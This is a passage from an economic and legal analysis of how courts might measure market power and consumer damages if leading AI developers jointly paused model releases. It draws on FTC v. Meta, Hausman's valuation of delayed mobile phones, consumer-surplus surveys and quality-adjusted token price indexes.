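| How share is measured | Share | Margin if r = 1 | Margin if r = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed models' tokens on OpenRouter | 22% | 10% | 4% |
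| Closed models' spending on OpenRouter | 75% | 43% | 27% |
| Subscribers in the example pause | 91% | 57% | 47% |

Measuring by spending at least gives more weight to the work that customers value more. Defendants would prefer to count tokens, which treats cheap rereading by an agent the same as difficult programming. The formula also assumes that everyone sells much the same product, which is truer of steel or wheat than of chatbots.

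Rivals' ability to expand depends on what they would be supplying. Any company with spare chips can run more copies of Kimi, so r could be high for performance that open-weight models already offer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that these models limit what closed developers can charge even if no customer switches, because customers could. For performance that no outsider has reached, however, r is close to zero until somebody trains a better model. Open-weight models can therefore keep the price of today's chatbots down without replacing the improvement that a pause delays.

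Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that concentration in the market for access to language models, measured by the sum of squared market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The market is still above the 1,800 points at which American antitrust enforcers start to worry about mergers.

### New rivals in FTC v. Meta

A court may also find that the market has changed by the time it decides the case. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020, claiming that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". The Commission defined that market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, mainly Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and left out TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Meta after a trial.

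By then, looking at friends' posts took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube both belonged in the market, and that adding TikTok alone was enough to defeat the Commission's case. Because the Commission wanted an injunction, it had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, regardless of its power in 2020. The Commission appealed in January 2026.

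The best evidence came from interruptions in people's use of apps, which showed where they went instead without anyone having to judge how similar the apps looked. When TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025, people spent more time on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in 2021, many people turned to TikTok and YouTube. Meta's expert also ran an experiment that paid people to use its apps less and recorded what they used instead.

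An economist could also use chatbot outages to see which products people switch to. If ChatGPT failed for an afternoon and its subscribers mostly opened Claude and Gemini, that would support a market limited to the leading American products. If many opened DeepSeek or Meta's assistant, that would support the defendants' case for a broader market. A short outage is an imperfect guide, though, because someone who needs an answer immediately may use a free app that they would not choose for six months.

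The ruling helps AI developers less than it might seem to, because a monopoly claim requires more market power than an ordinary rule-of-reason claim under Section 1, and Meta had no agreement with its rivals. The ruling on timing also has a limited effect on damages. If outsiders overtook the leaders in 2027, a court might see no need for an injunction, but subscribers could still claim damages for their earlier losses.

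### Catching up with a frozen frontier

Outside rivals would become more important as a pause went on, because they could keep improving while the paused labs' best models did not. On Raschka's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader in December 2026. The best closed score had risen by about that much in the previous 93 days, or a third of a point a day. If Moonshot improved at that pace, it would catch up in roughly three months, halfway through the example pause.

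The estimate depends on the period used. Over the previous 177 days, the best closed score rose from about 323 to 368, or only a quarter of a point a day. At that rate, Moonshot would need four months to catch up, and Amazon, 45 points behind, would need almost the whole pause. On cybersecurity, where the gap is six or seven months, the outsiders might not catch up before the pause ended.

Outside rivals also would not undo the harm by catching up with the frozen model, because subscribers already have it. The harm comes from the delay of a better model, worth another $2 a month to each subscriber, which now arrives after nine months instead of three. If outsiders stayed three months behind where the leaders would have been without the pause, they would match the better model at the six-month mark. A subscriber who switched that day would lose three months of the improvement instead of six.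 If all ten million switched, the total loss would fall from $120 million to $60 million. If only a quarter did, it would still be $105 million.

Customers who stayed might also benefit, because their chatbot would face an equally good competitor sooner than it otherwise would. If that forced the developers to cut the price by $1 for six months, subscribers would save $60 million, half of the original loss.

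All of this assumes that the followers can keep up their pace without leaders to learn from. Many of them copy published ideas, hire the leaders' researchers and train their own models on answers from frontier models, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level with several times less computing power. That is a big help to companies with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' computing power, but it mainly helps them catch up rather than overtake.

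In the example pause, the existing models would stay on sale, so followers could go on copying them. They could not copy the next model, because nobody would have trained it. Followers might therefore catch up with the existing models at their usual speed and then slow down. If they caught up after three months and then moved at half their old pace, they would match the next model only after nine months. The original developers would release it themselves at that point, so the loss would be back to $120 million.

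Observers disagree about how much the followers depend on copying the leaders' models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that copying played at most a relatively small part in the success of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and credits good work on data, algorithms and training. But Chinese companies released no notable flagship models for more than two months after the American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. The lull ended with Kimi K3.1 Pro. She Zongming (2026) considers it a clear counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. However, it is only one model, and the lull may have been a coincidence. A real pause would provide much better evidence, because the followers would either progress past the leaders' last models or stall near them.

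### Liability without proof of market power

A plaintiff may be able to avoid most of this argument. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. It argued that it had no market power because football competed with every other kind of programme. The Supreme Court replied that "the absence of proof of market power does not justify a naked restriction" on price or output. A naked restriction is one that only limits competition and isn't part of a useful joint project. The Court applied the rule of reason, because teams have to cooperate to play at all, but it made the NCAA justify the limit. It also found that the NCAA had market power.

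*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is closer to a pause because it concerned service rather than price. A group of dentists agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted for checking whether treatment was necessary. The Federal Trade Commission had not shown that anyone paid more, but the Court held that this did not matter because the dentists had withheld something that their customers wanted and that competition would probably have provided. That was direct proof of harm, so the Commission did not also need to prove market power. The dentists also argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and endanger patients, and the Court rejected that argument much as it had rejected the engineers' argument about safety.

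Subscribers could make the same argument about a better model that four developers agreed not to release. They would still need some idea of the market, since the dentists in the case made up a heavy majority of those practising in two parts of Indiana. The developers would probably rely on *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), in which the Court required a fuller analysis of an association's limits on advertising because the harm to customers was not obvious. They could argue that a pause linked to safety testing is not a naked restraint or a familiar kind of restraint.

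Condemning naked restrictions quickly makes economic sense because companies without market power would normally gain nothing by holding back their products together. Their agreement therefore suggests that they expected to keep their customers. This reasoning is weaker for a pause, because developers who feared a catastrophe might stop work even if they expected to lose customers to Moonshot or Meta.

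Even if a court found the pause illegal without measuring market power, the outside models would still matter when subscribers claimed damages. The developers could argue that subscribers lost little after switching to an equally good model, and they would ask those who stayed why they had not switched.

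## The late arrival of mobile phones: valuing an improvement that was delayed

The example pause assumes that a better model is worth an extra $2 a month to each subscriber. Plaintiffs would have to prove a figure like that without a market price, because the model would not yet be on sale. Economists have the same problem whenever a new product reaches the market late. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman estimated how much American consumers lost because regulators delayed voice messaging and mobile phones. His method also works for a delayed AI model, but it needs a large adjustment because chatbot subscribers would still have their existing models, while phone customers had no close substitute.

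### How regulators held back two telephone services

Cellular technology was ready for use by the early 1970s. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, had invented it and wanted to be the only provider in each city. Its potential competitors wanted the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to keep AT&T out. The FCC wavered until the early 1980s, when it decided to allow two providers per city. Service began in Chicago in late 1983, after it had already started in Scandinavia and Japan. Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years.

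Voice messaging, an answering service that the telephone company runs for its customers, arrived late for similar reasons. AT&T asked to offer it in 1981, but the FCC would not let the company combine it with ordinary telephone service. The court judgment that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering it. The restrictions ended in 1988 and the companies launched the service in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years late.

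The government caused both delays, so customers had no antitrust claim. But a pause would cause the same kind of loss, and by the 1990s there were sales figures to estimate it from. An estimate made in 1983 would have been badly wrong. Around that time AT&T predicted about one million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

### A price at which nobody buys

Hausman used an idea that the economist John Hicks published in 1940. If a product is not on sale, consumers are in the same position as if it cost so much that nobody bought it. The lowest price at which nobody would buy it is called the virtual price. Launching the product is then equivalent to cutting its price from the virtual price to the actual one, and consumers gain the area under the demand curve between those two prices.

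To draw the demand curve, Hausman needed to know how strongly customers respond to price. For voice messaging, he had data from 18 states for 1991 to 1994, with monthly prices between $2.80 and $11. Companies may charge more where demand is strong, which hides some of the effect of a high price. He therefore predicted each state's price from prices in other states, on the theory that they all reflect the same equipment costs. This nearly doubled the estimated elasticity, from –0.82 to –1.61, which means that a 1% price rise loses about 1.6% of subscribers. For cellular service, he used data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas for 1989 to 1993, where 160 minutes of calls cost between $55 a month in Buffalo and $125 in New York. The estimated elasticity for cellular was only –0.51.

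If demand is a straight line, the gain is a triangle. In *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* (2003), Hausman gives its area as:

S = (p × q) / (2 × η)

Here S is consumer surplus, p is the price, q is the quantity sold and η is the elasticity without its minus sign. About 16 million customers paid an average of $8 a month for voice messaging, or $1.54 billion a year. With η = 1.61, dividing by 2η gives a surplus of $477 million a year, which matches the $480 million in the 1997 study. The virtual price of voice messaging is p × (1 + 1/η), or about $13 a month. For cellular service, 42 million subscribers paid an average of $48.84 a month, or $24.6 billion a year, and the formula gives a surplus of about $24 billion a year.

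Hausman's main estimates are higher because he assumed that elasticity is the same at every price, which makes demand a curve that bends towards the axes instead of a straight line. This assumption gives a surplus of $1.27 billion a year for voice messaging. For cellular service it gives an infinite surplus, because elasticity is below one and customers therefore spend more in total whenever the price rises. He avoided this by counting only the gain since 1985, which came to $49.8 billion a year.

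He then asked what cellular service would have been worth in 1983 if it had already been on sale for ten years:

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---:|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as strong | $16.7 billion |

Over the whole delay, Hausman thinks consumers lost close to $100 billion.

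### The part of the demand curve that nobody has seen

The economist Ariel Pakes, who commented on the study, pointed out that measuring a new product's value requires knowing demand at prices that no company has ever charged. The data contain little information about demand at those prices, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. For voice messaging, the same elasticity gives $480 million if the demand curve is a straight line and $1.27 billion if it is curved.

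Hausman treated the straight-line estimate as a lower bound. Demand usually tails off gradually, because a few enthusiasts will pay far more than everyone else, and a straight line omits most of their surplus. He also thought a virtual price of $13 was low. A small business without voice messaging might have to pay $25 a month for a second telephone line, and using that as the virtual price raises his estimate to $2.1 billion. Pakes replied that economists mostly assume this gradual tail rather than observe it. He still found the lower bound convincing, because it was hard to imagine that the keenest customer would not pay $5 more than the going price.

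This kind of common-sense check works less well for the cellular figures. Hausman reports a virtual price of about $97, but the formula gives about $145 using his own numbers. A triangle that stopped at $97 would be worth only $12 billion a year, half the $24 billion he reports. The $24 billion estimate follows from the elasticity, but the $31 billion he gets by raising the virtual price to $125 does not.

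An estimate based on a straight-line demand curve will also be wrong if the elasticity is wrong. Timothy Bresnahan raised this problem about Hausman's earlier study of a new breakfast cereal, which also used prices in other places to predict local ones. If a national advertising campaign raises both demand and prices everywhere, customers appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated surplus is too large. Publicity about AI could bias estimates for chatbots in the same way. Even without this problem, uncertainty in the voice messaging elasticity gives a range of $235 million to $1.1 billion.

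In the 2003 article, Hausman acknowledges that the lower bound could fail if customers had an equally good alternative at a fixed price. He considers this unlikely for most products because people care about brands, but it could happen with AI. If Moonshot sold an equally good service for $21 a month, hardly anyone would pay $24 for a new version of ChatGPT, no matter how steep its demand curve looked at $20.

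Gregory Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, questioned the but-for world instead. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so prices after an earlier launch might have been much more than 50% higher. The FCC's plans from 1974 and 1975 would also have given each city a single provider, so Americans might have had mobile phones sooner but bought them from a monopoly. An AI model released six months earlier might similarly have cost more to run, and any extra charge to subscribers would reduce what they lost by waiting.

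### What Americans would want in return for giving up AI

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so subscription sales are a poor measure of what it is worth to them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead asked people to choose between keeping AI and receiving money. According to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis calculates the surplus as 82.3 million users times $98 a month times 12 months.

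Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with larger samples. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. Plotting the share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average surplus people get beyond anything they pay for the tools.

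| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

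These are answers to a survey question, and people may not do what they say. The average also depends heavily on the roughly 12% of respondents in March 2026 who refused even $500. The researchers counted their value as exactly $500, so this group contributes about $60 of the $124.50. If they meant what they said, the true average is higher, but if they just disliked the question, it could be much lower. The median of about $11 is less sensitive to their answers.

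People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the amount people demand the right measure for tools they already have. But subscribers never had the model that a pause delays, so the amount they would have paid for it is the more natural measure. It is also the amount used to define consumer surplus.

### A better model, not the first one

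A plaintiff can claim only the difference in value between the missing model and the existing ones. Nobody would have to give up AI during a pause, so none of these billions is an estimate of the harm. In the example pause, ten million subscribers lose $120 million by waiting for the better model. Treating them as if they had lost AI altogether, at $124.50 a month each for six months, would give $7.5 billion, about sixty times as much.

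The surveys give a rough idea of the increment's size. The average value per user rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026. If better models caused all of that rise, six months of progress was worth about $20 a month to the average user. But people also found more uses for AI and built it into their work, which could have raised its value without any new models. And the average slipped between March and July even though developers were still releasing better models. On this evidence, the increment could be anywhere from about zero to $20 a month.

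An experiment separates the two effects better. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers paid tasks to do with either no AI or one of 13 models. Having AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, equivalent to doing the same paid work in 45% less time. Using a model released a year later cut the time per task by only 8%, or about two minutes for a typical task. Half a year of progress would therefore save about 4%, less than a tenth of the gain from having AI at all. Applied very loosely to the survey average, that ratio suggests that half a year of progress is worth about $11 a month. However, the participants could use only a text chat, and today's agents may benefit more from a better model.

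Hausman's formula can also value an improvement. When the old version stays on sale, Hausman treats the new one as a separate product. Because the old version is a close substitute, demand for the new one is more elastic and the surplus triangle is smaller. The $2 in the example pause corresponds to an elasticity of 5. Ten million subscribers paying $20 a month spend $200 million, and dividing that by 10, twice the elasticity, gives a surplus of $20 million a month. The keenest subscriber would pay up to $24.

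Published elasticities for AI imply far larger increments. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model on OpenRouter, which implies an increment of $14 a month. The nearly flat relationship between price and use in *State of AI* implies at least $140. Neither figure is safe to use. An AI developer that faced an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, so the estimates probably understate customers' sensitivity to price. They also cover software developers who buy tokens, not people with subscriptions.

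Those software developers' use of new models is more informative. The leading models' share of OpenRouter tokens for programming halves in about nine weeks as customers move to newer ones. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation the share does not fall at all. An expert who assumed the same increment for every subscriber would overstate the loss for people who use a chatbot mainly to translate and understate it for programmers.

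We can also check the estimate against a developer's budget. If demand is linear and the company charges the most profitable price, consumers gain half as much from a new product as the company earns on it before fixed costs. So a developer that spent $300 million to train and launch a model, and expected at least to break even, implicitly expected customers to gain at least $150 million. Plaintiffs could look for such forecasts in the companies' internal documents. The reasoning fails if developers knowingly train models at a loss to win users or impress investors, which is plausible in this industry.

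### Catching up, or staying six months behind

The original estimate for the example pause covered only one late model. Suppose now that developers would normally release a new model every six months, and that each is worth $2 a month more than the last. The first would have arrived three months after the pause began. The total loss depends on when the later models arrive:

| Model | Without a pause | If developers catch up | If the delay is permanent |
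|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| Third | Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 21 |

If developers catch up, subscribers are one model behind from month 3 until the second model arrives in month 12. They lose $20 million a month for nine months, or $180 million.

If the delay is permanent, subscribers stay one model behind and keep losing $20 million a month. The total loss reaches $1.14 billion after five years and $2.34 billion after ten, which is thirteen times the loss with catch-up. Economists normally give less weight to losses in the distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the endless monthly losses are equivalent to a loss of about $2.4 billion today, and at 5% to $4.8 billion. If the number of subscribers grew as fast as the discount rate, the discounted total would have no limit.

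Whether developers catch up can change the estimate more than the other assumptions can. Doubling the increment or the number of subscribers doubles the loss, whether or not developers catch up. Even an increment of $20, the top of the range from the surveys, would raise the $180 million only to $1.8 billion. Catch-up determines how many months an expert multiplies by, and if it never happens, that number has no clear limit.

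A permanent delay is expensive only if progress continues at the same pace, though, because being six months behind matters less as progress slows. If each new model added half as much value as the one before, the losses would be $120 million, $60 million, $30 million and so on, and would never total more than $240 million.

How far developers catch up depends on what they stop during the pause. If they stop only training and release, they can keep installing chips and testing ideas, then start with a larger training run when the pause ends. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement in working time to greater computing power and 44% to better methods. If computing power kept growing but methods stood still, developers would resume about two and a half months behind rather than six. An agreement that also stopped research or data-centre construction would leave them further behind. The telephone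 delay also allowed some catching up. Chips kept improving while the FCC deliberated, so the first American customers got better phones than they would have had in 1973.

Competition would also make a permanent delay hard to sustain. If outside rivals stayed three months behind where the leaders would have been, they would be ahead of the paused developers for half of every six-month cycle. Subscribers who always switched to the best model would lose $10 million a month instead of $20 million. A plaintiff who claims a permanent delay therefore has to explain why outsiders would slow down too, or why subscribers would stay with developers that had fallen behind.

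### Why damages would be smaller than the loss

The delay of mobile phones shows how far lost consumer surplus can exceed an overcharge. Before 1983, Americans lost billions of dollars of surplus a year because they could not buy cellular service, but their overcharge was zero because they had paid nothing for it.

Chatbot subscribers do pay, but if their bills stayed the same, they would have no overcharge either, unless a court accepted a quality-adjusted price. Even then, the overcharge on a $20 monthly subscription could not exceed $20 a month, although a programmer might have valued the delayed model at $50 a month.

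Free users would probably get nothing. About three-quarters of the people in the March 2026 survey had no paid subscription, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median value was only about $3 a month higher for paying users than for free users, after accounting for other differences such as how often people used AI. Suppose the four developers also have 30 million free users who would have received the new models and valued each improvement at $1 a month. Over the same nine months, these users would lose $270 million, more than the subscribers would.

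A claim for a permanent delay is also hard to prove. Most of the $2.34 billion would fall years after the pause, so subscribers would have to come back to court and show that each new model was still late because of the six-month pause. Plaintiffs in drug cases have had trouble proving when even one product would have launched.

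## Token prices: measuring what users pay for a given level of performance

Surveys and experiments give only a rough idea of what a better AI model is worth. Prices offer another way to estimate it, because developers publish what they charge and independent testers score most of the important models on the same questions. Economists can use this data to calculate the price of a fixed level of performance and how fast it falls. If a pause interrupts that fall, customers pay more for the same performance than they otherwise would, which is a quality-adjusted overcharge.

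Data on token prices are unusually good, but estimates of how fast those prices normally fall range from 7% to more than 90% a year. In the example pause, using one end of this range instead of the other changes the estimated overcharge by a factor of 25.

### Paying by the token or by the month

Software developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider charges by the token and quotes prices per million tokens. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, finds that the median model's output price is three times its input price. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens, the intermediate work that many models produce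 before answering. Providers give a large discount on cached tokens, which are text stored from an earlier request.

In 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. At $1 for input and $3 for output, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs a quarter of a cent, so $20 would pay for 8,000 such exchanges.

A chatbot subscriber instead pays a fixed fee to use the service up to certain limits. The developer can raise those limits or add a better model without changing the fee. As in *Bryant*, token prices are therefore only indirect evidence of what subscribers would have gained.

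### Why the best model rarely gets cheaper

Developers of closed models seldom change a price after launch. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in only 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, which many companies can compete to host. New closed models also tend to launch at their predecessors' prices. For example, Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model with no change in the list price.

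The best available performance can become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running the record-holding model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. That cost rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times what the old one did, while anyone content with the old level of performance pays a tenth of what they used to.

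Prices per token can also mislead in the opposite direction, rising while the cost of a given level of performance falls. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost, according to Epoch AI. These figures imply that each token cost nearly three times as much.

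### Matching models at equal scores

The simplest quality-adjusted price index fixes a level of performance and follows the cheapest way to reach it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks, in four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions.
2. Go through later models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any before it.
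3. Set the first price to 100 and express the later ones as a percentage of it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the prices, which gives an average rate of decline.

For GPT-4's score, the result is:

| Cheapest model so far | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Index |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | 40 |
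| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | 0.32 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27, so the estimate depends on how the trend is measured. The decline was also uneven. The price fell by more than 90% in one week, between the releases of Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, and hardly moved in the last seven months.

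Across all its benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. It left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is a poor measure of the cost of an answer.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with that problem by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used to complete the benchmark. They found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the factor ranged from 1.7 for the lowest scores to 31 for the highest. For programming, they had only 21 observations, too few to rule out that costs had risen.

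*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), another Epoch AI study, provides the newest estimate. It finds that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in January 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question in mid-2026.

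### Adjusting for quality with a regression

Matching models at equal scores shows how the lowest price for a given score changed, but many customers never buy the cheapest adequate model. A hedonic index covers all models on sale. It uses a regression to estimate how much buyers normally pay for extra quality, then removes that amount from the change in prices. Economists have long used hedonic indexes for computers.

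Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index from 21,024 API prices. The first step was to combine scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of each model's capability. The second was to estimate this equation:

log p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε

Here p is the price of a model in a given month, θ is its capability, and β is how much price rises with capability. δₜ is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability, so the changes in δₜ form the index. The constant α sets the overall price level, and ε is the variation in price that capability and date do not explain. Because β changes over time, Zhu repeated the regression in overlapping 13-month periods and joined the results.

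A hand calculation roughly reproduces the index for January 2025 to July 2026. A typical value of β was 0.56, so a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 75% more. The average model on sale improved by 1.46 standard deviations in those 18 months. Multiplying 0.56 by 1.46 gives 0.82, or about 0.55 a year, and Zhu's more exact calculation gives 0.58. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 shows that the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%.

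Zhu compared this with a matched-model index, which follows the price of each individual model while it is on sale. That index fell by only 7% a year. If a developer replaces a $10 model with a much better $10 model, the index shows no change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index, so defendants could point out that the lowest estimate follows official practice. But the method leaves out new models' improvements, which are what a pause would delay.

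The gap between Zhu's 40% fall and Roodman's 13-fold fall (92%) is harder to explain. Part of it arises because Zhu's index averages over expensive models instead of tracking the cheapest. But even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level of capability. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. The two studies also cover different periods and benchmarks.

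### Agents and the cost of a finished task

Token prices are even less informative for agents. Agents work through a task in many steps and reread the same material at each one, so most of their tokens are cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that in a test of coding agents at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 90% of the tokens were cached input and under 4% were output, yet output made up more than half the bill. Epoch AI's 2025 series and Zhu's index both assume one output token for every three input tokens and no cached ones, which is reasonable for a chat but not for an agent.

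The number of tokens a task uses is also unpredictable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive attempt at a coding problem generally cost twice as much as its cheapest attempt at the same problem, and that using more tokens did not make success more likely.

The cost of a finished task would be a better basis for an index. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports cost and success rates for questions about a codebase and for writing software tests. The last two columns below convert these into the cost of one success, assuming that a user keeps trying until an attempt works:

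| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | With $5 of checking per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.35 | 15% | $2.33 | $35.67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | $1.15 | 35% | $3.29 | $17.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.90 | 40% | $4.75 | $17.25 |

The weakest model offers the most performance per dollar for a user who can check its work for free, but the strongest model does for a user who has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt. A pause that delayed a more reliable agent would hurt the second user much more.

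Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price had risen or fallen, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. An expert in a lawsuit could do better with the developers' usage records, which show how many tokens customers used each month.

### Scores that overstate progress

All these methods use benchmark scores to measure quality. When models have seen the questions during training, the price of a given level of performance appears to have fallen more than it has. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs consistent with this problem in six.

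Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the index substantially. Under one statistical method, the annual fall shrank from 59% to 32%. The index changed more because it depends on how much better one model is than another, while a ranking only shows which is better. Across all of Zhu's methods, the estimated fall ranged from 29% to 59% a year.

Small errors in benchmark scores matter most when a price index uses a score threshold. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those of Artificial Analysis and found an average difference of 2.9 percentage points. A cheap model that barely reaches the threshold in one organization's tests might miss it in the other's, and the index would then show the price drop months later.

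Benchmarks also omit qualities that customers care about, such as speed. Many customers stayed with closed models in 2025 even though, as Demirer and colleagues found, open-weight models with the same scores cost almost 90% less. So when a cheap model matches an old score, the price drop is worth less to many customers than it appears.

### How buyers respond to prices and new models

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to price. Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of –0.55, but quality differences between models distort this estimate. Comparing prices for the same model gave –1.08. Their preferred estimate, –1.11, compares companies that host the same model on the same day and controls for lasting differences in quality between hosts. By that estimate, a host that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.1% more tokens.

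This figure covers only open-weight models, because a closed model costs nearly the same from every host. It includes customers who switch hosts but keep using AI, so total demand for AI should respond less to price. OpenRouter also makes some of these switches automatically, by sending requests to cheaper hosts. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people would leave ChatGPT if its price rose or an upgrade didn't arrive.

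New releases are more revealing. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely fell. Customers evidently wanted the better version right away, and a pause would have made them wait. But many kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at the same price, so that upgrade was apparently worth little to them. Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash took few customers from other models and mostly added new use, which suggests that a delay can also harm people who are not yet buying anything.

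Most customers do not use the most capable model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 70 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, but nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 60 or less. During a pause, these customers could still switch to better existing models, while customers already using the best model could not.

Price differences between models give another estimate of what an upgrade is worth. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the index was associated with a 2.9% to 5.2% higher price, after controlling for other features of the model. Over 2025, the score of the model behind the median purchased token rose by 14 points, or about 7 points per half-year. At those rates, half a year of progress would add 23% to 44% to the price of a model if buyers had to pay for it.

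### Which price falls a pause would stop

Performance gets cheaper for several reasons, and a pause in training would affect only some of them. Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by comparing price trends for all models with those for open-weight models, whose hosts have little power to charge a markup. They attributed the difference to competition. They then removed an estimate of how fast hardware gets cheaper, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Their results imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to give the total:

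| Benchmark | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Hardware would keep improving during a pause, and developers could still compete on price. If a pause stopped all algorithmic gains and nothing else, about 30% of the price decline in science and 52% of the price decline in mathematics would continue, measured in logs.

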